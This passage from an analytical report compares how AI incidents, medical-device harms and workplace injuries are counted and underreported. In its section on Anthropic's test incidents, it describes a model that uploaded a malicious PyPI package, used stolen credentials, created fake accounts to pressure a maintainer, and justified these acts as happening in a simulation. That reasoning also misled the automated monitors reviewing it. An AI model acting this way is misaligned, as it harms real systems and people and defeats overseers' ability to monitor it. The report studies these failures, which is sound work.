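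Figures from other companies would help, particularly because OpenAI's share of chatbot users fell from around 80% to 60% during 2024 and 2025. Mengesha and colleagues found that Google had released no comparable figure for its Gemini chatbot by May 2026. OpenAI has warned that its future measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones because it expects to change its taxonomies and methods.

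### Deciding when a model misbehaved

Anthropic's break-ins raised the question of what caused them, as well as how many there were. Researchers call a model misaligned when it does not reliably act as its developers intend. A fault in the model may reappear wherever people use that model, whereas engineers can fix a fault in the test environment.

At first, Anthropic mostly blamed the environment. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open. On 30 July Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that connects a model to a test). By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to failed security and two alignment problems.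 On 9 September Anthropic called Claude's actions misaligned. A count of Anthropic's misalignment incidents would have risen from zero to at least three in six weeks, without any new break-in.

New experiments led to the change. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. In its July account, Anthropic accepted that the model believed this.

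Researchers later restarted the model from various points in the transcript and changed the evidence in front of it. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change its behaviour, and only unambiguous proof stopped it. Separate copies of the model that were shown the same evidence without the preceding task were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and regretted relying on Claude's stated beliefs.

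Anthropic tested automated monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. The monitors missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Any classifier, whether a company or a program, can make the same mistake if it relies on the explanation given by the system it is evaluating.

The July account had also described another model's behaviour as encouraging because it stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. When researchers reran that episode, the model kept attacking in most of the new runs. Anthropic now thinks the original outcome may have been luck.

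Anthropic's first label made its models look better, but that does not prove bias. The company published six days after finding the incidents, before it had run the experiments, and later replaced the label with a less flattering one. However, it made the final change while METR was preparing to investigate with wide access to transcripts and staff, so the case does not clearly show how a developer acts without outside scrutiny.

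The incident at AISI is a rare case in which two organisations examined the same event. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

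Anthropic writes that these actions "impacted real people and organizations", while AISI (2026) states that "no real-world harm was caused". Both can be true, because dealing with fake accounts may affect a maintainer without causing anything that AISI would call harm. But a database that excludes near misses could include the incident based on Anthropic's description and leave it out based on AISI's.

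AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model reasons that its surroundings are simulated.

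The rule would make labels more consistent, and a model's explanation of its behaviour could not change them. But some models may attack only because they have correctly recognised a simulation, and the rule would count that against them. Developers look better if the fault lies in the test, and AISI, as the tester, has the opposite interest. In this case, AISI also tightened the security of its tests, which suggests it accepted part of the blame.

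The rates from the two sets of tests cannot be compared, because AISI knew that its model had internet access, while Anthropic's total includes every run in which a model might have had it. AISI's nine runs out of 43 come to 21%, while Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about 0.004%.

Companies can sometimes block the publication of outside reviews. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's assessment of part of an internal report. It did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But readers would not normally learn of a vetoed review, so published reviews may be more favourable than the full set. METR expects different terms for future reviews.

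### What companies tell investors

Registered US companies must publish the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, including risks from AI. *Whose Risks Count?*, released in November 2026, examined whether companies had warned of the kinds of harm that their AI systems later caused.

The researchers merged three public databases into a set of 9,001 incidents and collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies involved in them. Language models sorted the incidents and the relevant passages from the filings into 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had suitable filings from both before and after the incident, so the researchers could see when it had disclosed that type of risk.

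| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

In November 2024, Google's chatbot told a student to die, a type of harm that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned of in its filings. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, but Alphabet mentioned no risk of that type in its filings before or after.

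Companies disclosed the relevant risk, either before or after the incident, for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, and for 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and concentrated power. Differences in how much companies disclose are unlikely to explain this gap. When the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents, 29% of social harms had a prior warning, compared with 1% in the actual data.

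Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%). Even when a company's filing already covered the type of risk, the company usually left its discussion of that risk unchanged after the incident or made only general edits.

These results measure what companies think investors need to know. A misleading AI image in Google's search results may harm the people it deceives but have a trivial financial effect on a company with Alphabet's revenue. Similarly, companies never disclosed the relevant risk for 42% of fraud incidents, many of which involved scammers using a platform's AI. The victims lost the money, and US law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post.

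A filing also warns about a type of risk, so a single sentence can match hundreds of incidents. The share of incidents without any matching warning fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in early 2026. Companies may have become more open, or their lawyers may have added standard paragraphs about AI after ChatGPT's release. Disclosure rose across many risk types at the same time, which fits either explanation.

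For the same reason, the 50% is not a rate of concealment, and the researchers do not treat a missing warning as a breach of the law. The figure also depends on how finely they divide the risks. The share of incidents without a warning falls to 42% with seven broad categories instead of 24, and to 26% if a warning about any AI harm is enough. The 1.7% better reflects how rarely companies volunteer their own incidents in filings, though the SEC has no AI-specific rule that requires them to. The study does not cover private companies, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

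Lawmakers could require actual counts in these filings. US mine operators must include their safety records, and *Whose Risks Count?* cites evidence that injuries fell after that requirement began.

### Deaths and malfunctions in medical-device reports

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already requires medical device manufacturers to report each death or serious injury that a device may have caused, and each malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. Hospitals and importers have reporting duties too. Whoever files the report chooses its category, and the report goes into a public database called MAUDE.

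Each report in the database has both a category and a written account, so researchers can check one against the other. *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (Lalani et al., 2021) describes a search of reports from 1991 to 2020 for phrases such as "patient expired". The search found 290,141 reports of serious injury or death, of which 151,145 were in the death category. The researchers read samples of the rest and estimated that 23% of them, about 31,552 reports, also described a patient's death. Around 17% of all the deaths were therefore in the wrong category.

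Under FDA rules, reporters should choose "death" when the cause is unknown, so doubt about the device's role does not justify labeling a death as an injury or malfunction. The label also affects review, because deaths are the only category in which the FDA routinely reviews every report. The share of mislabeled deaths was higher for one heart device, the MitraClip, with 97 of 392 deaths reported as injuries or malfunctions, according to Cardiovascular News' *Device deaths are under reported, says research letter*.

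ICIJ's *Medical device-related deaths being ‘miscategorized’ in key US database, study finds* treats the result as evidence that device makers and others underreport deaths. They had reported these deaths, but in the wrong category. A company that wanted to hide a death would be unwise to describe it in a public database, but it can still benefit from a wrong category, because the category determines whether the FDA routinely reviews the report. The study does not compare manufacturers with hospitals, so it cannot show how much of the error comes from manufacturers' self-interest.

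Late reporting also distorts the count. AHCJ's *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025) describes a study of 4.4 million reports from 2019 to 2022. Manufacturers filed 71% within the required 30 days and 9.1% more than 180 days after the event. The late reports included 1,004 deaths. A total compiled six months after a year ends would miss roughly one in eleven reports of events from that year's last weeks.

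Reports about AI devices can also overstate the harm the devices cause. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports to 823 devices cleared by the FDA. Only two reports were classified as deaths, both of people who used the same blood-glucose monitor. The company recorded one death as unrelated to the device, and there was no indication that the device was involved in the other. Another company reported a missed heart problem as an injury, although an analyst had missed it and the software had worked.

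Legal caution may explain some of these reports, although Babic and colleagues could not test the companies' motives. They also warn that many reports do not necessarily mean a product is dangerous. Two products, the glucose monitor and a system for identifying microbes, account for 594 of the 943 reports, and their makers may report more diligently. A hospital monitoring platform had only two reports, but both times it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

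Someone also has to decide which devices contain AI. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 reports for 36 devices, about half as many reports as Babic and colleagues found for a somewhat different set of devices. The standard codes for the cause of a failure do not identify which devices contain AI, because the main software category includes both ordinary programs and AI systems, according to *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*.

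In both studies of AI devices, more than 90% of the reports were classed as malfunctions. That category was designed for equipment that breaks, but AI can fail without breaking. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that tells a patient there is an 80% chance of a disease. If the patient is healthy, the device may still be accurate, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives 100 patients the same estimate and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly wrong, but no single case reveals the error. A manufacturer could honestly report every individual malfunction and still leave this failure out of the count.

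## Workplace injuries recorded by employers

The study of deaths in the FDA's database could only compare each report's category with the written account in the same report. Workplace injuries allow a better check. US employers record their own workers' injuries, and a high count can lose them contracts or lead to inspections. But injured workers often file insurance claims too, so researchers can check whether the employer recorded the injury in each claim.

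### From an accident to a national rate

Before an employer records a warehouse worker's cut hand, the worker has to tell a supervisor, and the employer has to decide whether work caused the injury and whether it was serious enough to record. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal safety regulator, considers an injury serious enough if it requires medical treatment beyond first aid or leads to lost work time, restricted duties, transfer to another job or loss of consciousness, according to *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO.

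The employer enters the case in a log. Each year the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) surveys a sample of about 230,000 employers and estimates national figures from their logged cases. The rate is the number of cases divided by the hours worked, multiplied by 200,000, which is roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. Exposure is much easier to measure here than for a chatbot, because employers already track hours.

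In 2009, 83% of employers did not generally have to keep an injury log, because they had fewer than 11 employees or belonged to an industry with historically low injury rates. They had to start one if BLS selected them for its survey.

OSHA's regulation, *29 CFR Part 1904*, states that recording an injury does not mean that the employer was at fault or broke a safety rule. But a bonus or a contract can still depend on the number of recorded injuries, regardless of who was to blame, so this statement only partly removes the incentive to record fewer.

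### Where a case can drop out

*Occupational Injury and Illness Surveillance* (Azaroff, Levenstein and Wegman, 2002) describes each step between the accident and the statistics as a filter that stops some cases. Mengesha and colleagues' funnel for AI incidents works the same way, but for workplace injuries, researchers have measured the losses at several steps.

Workers often do not report injuries and illnesses to their employers. Azaroff and colleagues cite a study of 98 employees at several industrial facilities, of whom more than 85% had a work-related injury or illness and 30% had lost time or needed restricted work because of it. Fewer than 5% had officially reported a problem. In a survey of construction workers in ISHN's *Why construction workers don't report injuries*, more than a quarter had left at least one injury unreported during their careers. Some wanted to stay eligible for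 safety prizes, and others feared that the employer would not hire them again.

Workers in insecure jobs have more to fear from reporting an injury. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* (2021) estimated that 22.6% of injuries to precariously employed workers went unreported, compared with 15% for standard employees.

Once an employer knows about an injury, it can influence the treatment. One clinician told GAO about a manager who took an injured worker from one provider to another until one certified that first aid was enough. Some companies treat injuries on site and classify the care as first aid. Whether an injury is recorded depends on the treatment, so when a worker gets too little care, the injury also goes unrecorded.

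Employers can also use their own criteria for recording injuries. In 1997 OSHA cited a plastics plant whose human resources manager recorded an injury only if it led to hospitalisation, cost more than $200 to treat or required three doctor's appointments. Azaroff and colleagues report that managers at a baseball-cap factory lowered their count by adding new injuries to the reports of old ones.

### How many cases the survey missed

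Rosenman, Kalush and colleagues (2006), in *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness is Missed*, compared the BLS survey in Michigan with records from workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for treatment and part of the lost wages after an injury at work. They matched the 1999 to 2001 records person by person for people who had missed more than seven days of work. After weighting the sample to represent the state, they found an average of 79,379 such cases a year in at least one of the two sources. The survey contained only 30,800 of them, so it had missed 61%. The figure rises to 68% with capture–recapture, a method that uses the overlap between sources to estimate the cases that neither recorded.

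A second comparison, covering injuries and illnesses of any length, gave a much smaller gap, with 74% of the cases appearing in the survey. The researchers had only company totals, so they calculated this figure by assuming that all the cases in a company's shorter list were also in its longer one. A company with ten cases in the survey and ten entirely different insurance claims would have appeared to have no cases missing. Matching individuals can make the gap look too large, because a misspelt name can make one injury look like two, and 90% of the survey's records lacked a Social Security number. Rosenman and colleagues counted doubtful matches as matches to limit this error.

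Their widely quoted conclusion, that Michigan had about 869,000 injuries and illnesses a year rather than the official 282,000, is less secure. It depends on the assumption that the survey misses the same share of minor cases as of cases with more than a week off work. Yet the paper cites older checks of employers' records in which under-recording was two to three times as common for lost-workday injuries as for all cases. If that was also true in Michigan, 869,000 is too high.

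Boden and Ozonoff (2008), in *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, extended the method to six other states. They counted only injuries that kept someone off work for longer than the insurance waiting period, which was seven days in New Mexico and three elsewhere. Their simplest estimate treats the two systems as independent. But an employer that reports an injury to one is probably more likely to report it to the other, in which case both systems miss more injuries than this estimate suggests. The table's middle column gives the estimates if the odds of an insurance record are five times higher for injuries that are in the survey.

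| Share of lost-time cases recorded, 1998–2001 | BLS survey, systems independent | BLS survey, systems linked | Workers' compensation, systems independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia | 76% | 71% | 91% |
| Minnesota | 68% | 53% | 65% |
| Wisconsin | 65% | 53% | 75% |
| Oregon | 56% | 45% | 77% |
| Washington | 55% | 52% | 93% |
| New Mexico | 51% | 37% | 67% |

Even on the cautious assumption, the survey missed almost 340,000 cases in the six states. Workers' compensation records missed more than 180,000.

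Some of the apparent underreporting may be due to errors in matching records. In Boden and Ozonoff's data for Washington, the survey contained 52% of the compensation cases. Wuellner, Adams and Bonauto (2016), in *Unreported Workers' Compensation Claims to the BLS Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, used unemployment-insurance data to link the state's records more accurately and found 70%. They also studied later years, so employers' reporting may have improved.

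The share of claims reported varies widely between employers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published the study's results by industry, which range from 48% for information and finance to 84% for state government. If both had five claims per 100 workers, the survey would show 2.4 for information and finance and 4.2 for state government, which would look far more dangerous only because it reported more of its claims. The Bureau's results by size show that workplaces with 1,000 or more employees reported 86% of claims, and those with 11 to 49 reported 61%.

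### Incentives and ignorance

Researchers cannot tell from a missing case why the employer left it out. Researchers and labour representatives told GAO that employers worry about insurance premiums, which rise with injury rates, and about contract bids, particularly in construction. Premiums cannot explain every omission, because the matching studies mostly found injuries for which a claim already existed, and leaving such an injury off the log saves nothing on the premium. Premiums better explain the cases missing from both systems, which Boden and Ozonoff estimate at about 69,000.

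GAO also surveyed a representative sample of doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who specialise in occupational health. Of these clinicians, 53% said company officials had pressed them to play down injuries or illnesses, and 47% said workers had. More than a third said officials or workers had asked them for inadequate treatment that would keep a case off the log. These percentages measure how many clinicians reported such pressure, not how often it occurred or how many injuries went unrecorded.

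Rewards for injury-free periods may be one source of the pressure from workers. Anyone who reports an injury can lose a prize for themselves and their colleagues. Among clinicians whom workers had pressured, 61% knew of such a scheme at a workplace they served, compared with 41% of the others. This does not prove that the schemes caused the pressure, because dangerous workplaces might be more likely to have both. Seventy-two percent of clinicians said that the schemes motivated workers to work safely, and more than three-quarters believed that workers sometimes hid injuries because of them. If recorded injuries fall after a company introduces a bonus, the reason could be safer work or hidden injuries.

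Two-thirds of the clinicians had also seen workers afraid of discipline for reporting an injury. Managers can encourage or reduce that fear, which psychologists study as part of safety climate, employees' shared sense of how seriously their organisation takes safety. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti examined the effect of safety climate on companies' underreporting in a 2008 paper listed among Washington State University's *Workplace Safety Publications*. If the companies with the worst climates also hide the most injuries, recorded rates will understate the difference between them and safer companies.

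There is also plenty of evidence that employers don't know the recording rules. Wuellner and Bonauto (2014), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Employer Recordkeeping and Underreporting in the BLS Survey*, interviewed the people who kept injury records at 110 workplaces in Washington. Only about one in ten followed all four recording rules the researchers checked. Record keepers at just 19 of the 53 workplaces that supervised temporary workers knew they had to log those workers' injuries.

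*Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization*, a 2022 study from Michigan, cites this result as 90% of employers failing to record injuries correctly. Some of the mistakes added cases, such as logging every injury that led to a medical visit, so the 90% should not be read as the share of employers who hid or lost cases. This mistake was more common among employers with complete reports (24%) than among those with missing claims (5%). None of the four rule violations predicted missing claims.

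The use of injury data to judge the performance of supervisors or record keepers did predict missing claims. A third of the 42 workplaces with missing claims used the data this way, compared with 13% of the 68 without. The comparison is suggestive at best, because it rests on roughly 14 workplaces against 9 and does not adjust for size. A large employer has more claims to miss, and a single missing claim put a workplace in the first group. Large employers may also be more likely to have formal performance reviews.

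Asking employers directly does little to separate the motives. In *Employer Reasons for Failing to Report Eligible Workers' Compensation Claims*, Rappin, Wuellner and Bonauto asked Washington employers about specific claims missing from their 2012 reports, and their findings included failure to follow the recording rules. But a labour blog's post on the study, *Reasons employers don't report injuries* (2016), points out that ignorance is a more acceptable answer than evasion.

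A court can go further because it can examine what a record keeper knew. J. J. Keller's *Injury and Illness Recordkeeping* describes a case against a steel-pipe manufacturer whose safety manager blamed the violations on inadequate information. The judge rejected that explanation because the manager knew OSHA's rules and knew first-hand about most of the incidents. The company disputed that its violations were wilful.

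Ignorance of the recording rules is clearly widespread, but it can add cases as well as remove them, so honest mistakes in different logs may offset each other. Nearly all the financial incentives favour a lower count, and the deliberate omissions they encourage will not offset each other.

### Definitions and dates

Some of the gap comes from differences in what injury logs and compensation files record, rather than from either motive. Wiatrowski (2014), in *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data*, makes this argument for BLS, whose survey was under criticism. An injury from horseplay belongs in the log but might not qualify for compensation, while an injury from preparing one's own lunch qualifies in some states but does not belong in the log. If a machine crushes a worker's finger and a surgeon amputates it months later, the log may show a crushing while the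 insurance file shows an amputation.

Timing matters more, because BLS starts collecting reports soon after the year ends, while insurers keep updating their files. *Characteristics of Injuries Not Reported by Employers* (Wuellner, Adams and Bonauto, 2017) found that in one in five Washington claims, the worker first missed work after the survey year. Even an honest employer could not have reported those as lost-time cases for that year.

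Matching is also harder when a company has several sites, because BLS usually samples individual sites and insurers file claims by company. Wiatrowski reports that in one state the survey captured 41% of cases at companies with several sites and 49% at companies with one. In another state, it captured 62% and 77%. A large gap therefore remains even at single-site companies, where matching is easiest.

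Timing doesn't account for all of the rest. Wuellner and Bonauto excluded claims in which the injury, the treatment or the first payment came too late for the survey, but 42 of their 110 workplaces still had at least one claim missing from it. BLS's own research programme concluded that the survey undercounts by an amount that varies with the state and the method, and found no single prominent cause.

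### What audits, penalties and publication changed

OSHA used to audit the logs of about 250 of some 130,000 worksites in high-hazard industries each year. The audits found records from 2003 to 2005 more than 90% accurate, which is hard to reconcile with a survey that missed a quarter to a half of lost-time cases in six states. The audits covered only larger worksites in certain industries, and they relied on documents that the employer supplied. Inspectors interviewed workers in only about half of the audits, usually some two years after the injuries, when many of the workers had left. GAO recommended mandatory interviews and faster audits, and OSHA agreed.

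Late audits also weaken penalties. OSHA could once cite an employer for an omission up to five years old, but a federal appeals court cut the limit to six months, according to Wiatrowski. An audit two years after an injury would therefore come too late for a citation. OSHA amended its recording rules in December 2016, but Congress made it remove the amendments the following year.

OSHA also used recorded injury rates to choose which worksites to inspect. Dangerous worksites that recorded injuries honestly were therefore more likely to be inspected than those that hid them.

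The law firm Fisher Phillips (2016) explained to employers that a 2016 OSHA rule required electronic filing, public posting of injury data and protection for workers who report injuries. OSHA's *Recordkeeping Policies and Procedures Manual* (2025), which replaced a 2004 version, includes guidance on that protection. Publication lets workers and unions notice missing injuries, but it also makes a high number more embarrassing for employers. The matching studies described here use older data, so they cannot show which effect is stronger.

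In 1987 a National Academy of Sciences report showed that BLS estimates missed half of acute work-related deaths. Since 1992 BLS has instead counted deaths by combining death certificates, police statements, coroners' reports, news stories and other documents, with an average of four documents for each death. This is a better solution than policing employers, and BLS can afford it for fewer than 5,000 deaths a year. But BLS judged it too expensive for the nearly 4 million injuries and illnesses that employers recorded in 2011.

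Death counts also provide a rough check on the trend in recorded injuries. From 1992 to 2007, the recorded rate of non-fatal injuries generally fell, but the death rate stopped falling after 2001. Growing under-recording of injuries could explain the difference, since deaths are harder to leave out. A 2002 change in the recording rules could also explain it, because the change makes earlier and later injury rates hard to compare.

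### What carries over to AI developers

A developer that logs AI incidents is in much the same position as an employer that logs injuries, and its records would have several of the same weaknesses. The threshold for recording an incident should not depend on how the company responds to it. If a regulator counted only the chatbot conversations that a developer passed to human reviewers, the developer could lower its count by passing on fewer, just as an employer can lower its injury count by offering only first aid. Developers should also avoid tying the pay of safety staff or product managers to low incident counts.

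There also needs to be a clear rule for who records incidents involving contractors. Many employers did not know who should log a temporary worker's injury. AI systems could have the same problem, because they often involve a model's developer, another company that builds a product on the model and perhaps a third that tests it. Each could assume that another will report the incident.

The greatest difference is in how much the victim knows. A worker with a cut hand knows about the injury and usually knows where it happened. The victims of an AI incident may not notice it, as happened with Claude's break-ins. Someone misled by a chatbot about a medicine may never connect their illness with the advice.

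Occupational disease is a closer comparison for such harms. Azaroff and colleagues describe a review of 67 asthma patients' charts, in which 14 cases were work-related. Doctors had asked only two of those 14 patients about their jobs and had linked none of the cases to work. Clinicians who do not ask about chatbots will miss AI's role in the same way.

AI harms also lack an equivalent of workers' compensation, which gives injured workers a financial reason to report and creates a record that the employer does not control. A lawsuit can do something similar, but only for the few people who sue. Hospital records cover many more people, but BLS's researchers found that they seldom showed whether an injury was work-related. Often the only clue was that workers' compensation had paid the bill. For AI harms, the insurer listed on a hospital bill would not show that a chatbot was involved.

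## Counts built from news reports, volunteers and users

AI incidents have no second record like workers' compensation, so anyone outside the companies has to count them from what reaches the public, mostly news stories but also court papers and users' own accounts.

### How the collections are made

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers. By spring 2026 they had sent it 5,866 submissions, from which its editors had built 1,460 incidents, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Most submissions are news articles, but people also send academic papers, legal filings and social media posts. 123 named contributors sent 4,932 of the submissions, an average of 40 each, and an unknown number of anonymous people sent the other 934. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across rather than searching systematically, though some set up keyword alerts or use translation software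 to find foreign stories. With so few people involved, the yearly total could fall simply because a handful of them lost interest.

Editors then decide whether a report describes a new incident or one they already have. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes cases that are hard to decide. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children ended up in foster care. Editors could enter the scandal as one incident or as one per family, and it has no clear beginning or end. A translation program that makes the same offensive mistake for thousands of people raises a similar question. The database's proposed term for such a repeat is "variant", meaning an event with the same causes, similar harms and the same system as a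 known incident.

A public catalogue of software vulnerabilities inspired the database. The catalogue gives each vulnerability one identifier, no matter how many computers it affects. Similarly, the database's 1,460 incidents are closer to a list of the ways AI has failed than to a count of how often it has failed.

The OECD's monitor is almost entirely automated. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains what happens to the events that mention AI:

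1. A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, based on a summary of each.
2. The models then sort the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label. If two out of three articles describe a hazard, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard.
3. Another model writes a title, summary and other details from three articles, chosen by how highly their outlets rank in their own countries.
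4. Software finds the ten most similar events already in the monitor, and a model decides whether the new one belongs with any of them.

All these models come from OpenAI, so OpenAI's models also assess events involving its own products. The entries on Adam Raine's death show no sign of favouritism, since the model classified ChatGPT as having led to harm.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* collects articles for four days after an event. The OECD acknowledges that anything published later is likely to become a separate event, and that it doesn't independently verify the stories. Its overview gives the monitor's output as around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. The monitor's own total was 14,530 in spring 2026 and about 19,051 in mid-November, an increase of roughly 25 a day, which fits the higher figure better. The AI Incident Database adds about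 one incident a day, judging by the 101 incident numbers it used from August to October 2025, which Atherton (2025) lists in *AI Incident Roundup*.

People also curate the AIAAIC Repository, whose name includes "controversies" as well as incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* found 2,872 distinct incidents in the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC combined, so more than a thousand of them are probably only in AIAAIC.

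### Why the OECD's total is so much larger

The same study rescreened the OECD's records and kept only those in which AI had contributed to actual harm, which ruled out ordinary malware and general IT failures. It then merged records of the same event, including later lawsuits and investigations. This left 6,129 incidents that neither of the other databases contained.

The researchers don't state how many records they dropped or merged, but the monitor already listed 9,218 incidents in spring, so they probably dropped or merged at least a third of them. Not all of these were mistakes, because the researchers also merged OECD records into matching entries from the other two databases.

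Even after this cleaning, the OECD supplied more than twice as many incidents as the other two databases combined, so most of the gap must come from how much news its software reads, with bad entries adding to it. Some duplicates probably remain, since the researchers told their language model to keep records apart when unsure. They thought wrongly merging two incidents was worse than leaving a duplicate, because it would erase one of them. Their first search also grouped only records dated within 45 days of each other, so it could have missed two entries on Raine's death that were eight months apart.

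A few of the monitor's entries from 13 and 14 November 2026 illustrate the difficulty of counting events from news.

| Entry in the OECD monitor | Label | Difficulty for a count |
|---|---|---|
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Hazard | A policy debate, with no particular event behind it |
| A maker of military robots fails to pay its staff | Hazard | The failure was financial |
| Scammers clone the voice of a Greek couple's daughter | Incident | The mother saw through it, and the couple lost no money |
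| Ukraine shares combat videos for training military AI | Incident | Any deaths would belong to other events |
| Microsoft outage that also affects its Copilot assistant | Incident | Microsoft denies that AI caused the outage |
| Polish court rules against a company that cloned an actor's voice | Incident | None, since a court established the violation |

According to the explanation attached to the Greek entry, attempted harm is sufficient, but the OECD's written definition requires actual harm. The entry also lists psychological harm, which might have met that requirement. The scam would qualify as a near harm in the AI Incident Database without anyone having to show actual harm.

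The last two rows each add one to the total, although AI's role is better established in one than in the other. Screening the records again did not remove this difference, because *Whose Risks Count?* also counts harm that has only been alleged in a lawsuit, complaint or investigation. Requiring a court ruling or an admission would make the list more reliable but far shorter, and most of the cases would be old because courts take years.

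The choice of database can affect the count more than any of these rules. Of the 1,331 child-related incidents in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, 1,143 came from the OECD, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The study removed duplicates, so some of the incidents credited to the OECD may also appear in the other databases. Even so, researchers using only the AI Incident Database could have found just a small fraction of the total.

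### Chatbots and self-harm, counted six ways

In their study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues also had to decide how many harms each matching database entry represented. One entry can describe a single death or thousands of conversations, so they had a language model estimate the number of harms.

The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide, and twelve for 2025. Of the twelve, six were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three were safety tests in which chatbots had given bad replies, and three were composite entries, which cover many possible harms in one general story. The first composite was based on a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on the platform Character.AI, the second on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the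 third on an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm, including suicide. The model estimated that the twelve entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, almost all of them from the last two composites.

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| AI Incident Database, individual cases only | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
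| AI Incident Database, estimated harms in all matching entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | 5,000–55,000 times |
| OECD monitor, matching entries | 8 | 77 | 10 times |
| OECD monitor, harms after removing duplicates and composites | 1 | 4 | 4 times |
| Estimate from usage data, including OpenAI's figures | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |

The jump to five or six figures reflects the publication of two general stories and is not evidence of a trend in harm. OpenAI's statement describes users in distress, who may or may not have received a bad reply, so it is better evidence of exposure than of harm. The statement also comes from the developer, so a count that includes it partly repeats the company's own figure, which defeats the purpose of consulting an outside source.

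Cleaning the OECD's list by hand cut it by 96%, from 77 entries to three individual cases. That is a much larger cut than the study of company filings probably made across all topics. The three cases involved four harms, presumably because one was a murder-suicide. If a death leads to a lawsuit, news outlets can cover it again at each hearing, and each round of coverage can create another entry. Duplicates are therefore likely to be most common for the incidents that attract the most attention.

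The smaller database also listed more individual cases in 2025, with six against three in the OECD's monitor. Part of the difference may be that its six include suicidal thoughts that did not lead to physical harm.

### What journalists choose to cover

According to Mengesha and colleagues, a likely entry in these databases is an American chatbot whose shocking reply goes viral and draws a statement from the company. A credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country is unlikely to be recorded, though it may affect far more people. No applicant can see the pattern or afford to pursue it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem.

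The AI Incident Database's own blog raises similar concerns, listing political bias, conflicts of interest and readers' tastes among the influences on what news outlets report.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, measured some of these differences. They collected English-language articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used a language model to identify the negative effects described in the articles and sort them into types of risk.

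Socioeconomic and environmental risks, such as job losses, were the most common type overall, but they made up a much smaller share in Indian and Israeli outlets than in outlets from the other four countries. Within the United States, left-leaning outlets wrote most about these risks, while right-leaning ones wrote most about malicious use. A database that drew mainly on one side of the American press could rank the dangers of AI differently from one that drew on the other. Outlets paid less attention to risks from how people interact with AI, such as relying too much on a chatbot.

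These results measure the risks that articles discuss, which may not be incidents. They can't show that an outlet ignored something that happened, and part of the variation between countries may reflect real differences in how people there use AI. Allaham and colleagues could download only 31,252 of the 178,172 articles they selected, partly because of paywalls, so free news sites are overrepresented in the sample.

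The OECD's monitor is less tied to English-speaking countries. Of 16 entries from 13 and 14 November 2026, only three concerned the United States, and the rest were spread across Europe and East Asia. None concerned Africa or Latin America, though two days is too short to conclude much from that.

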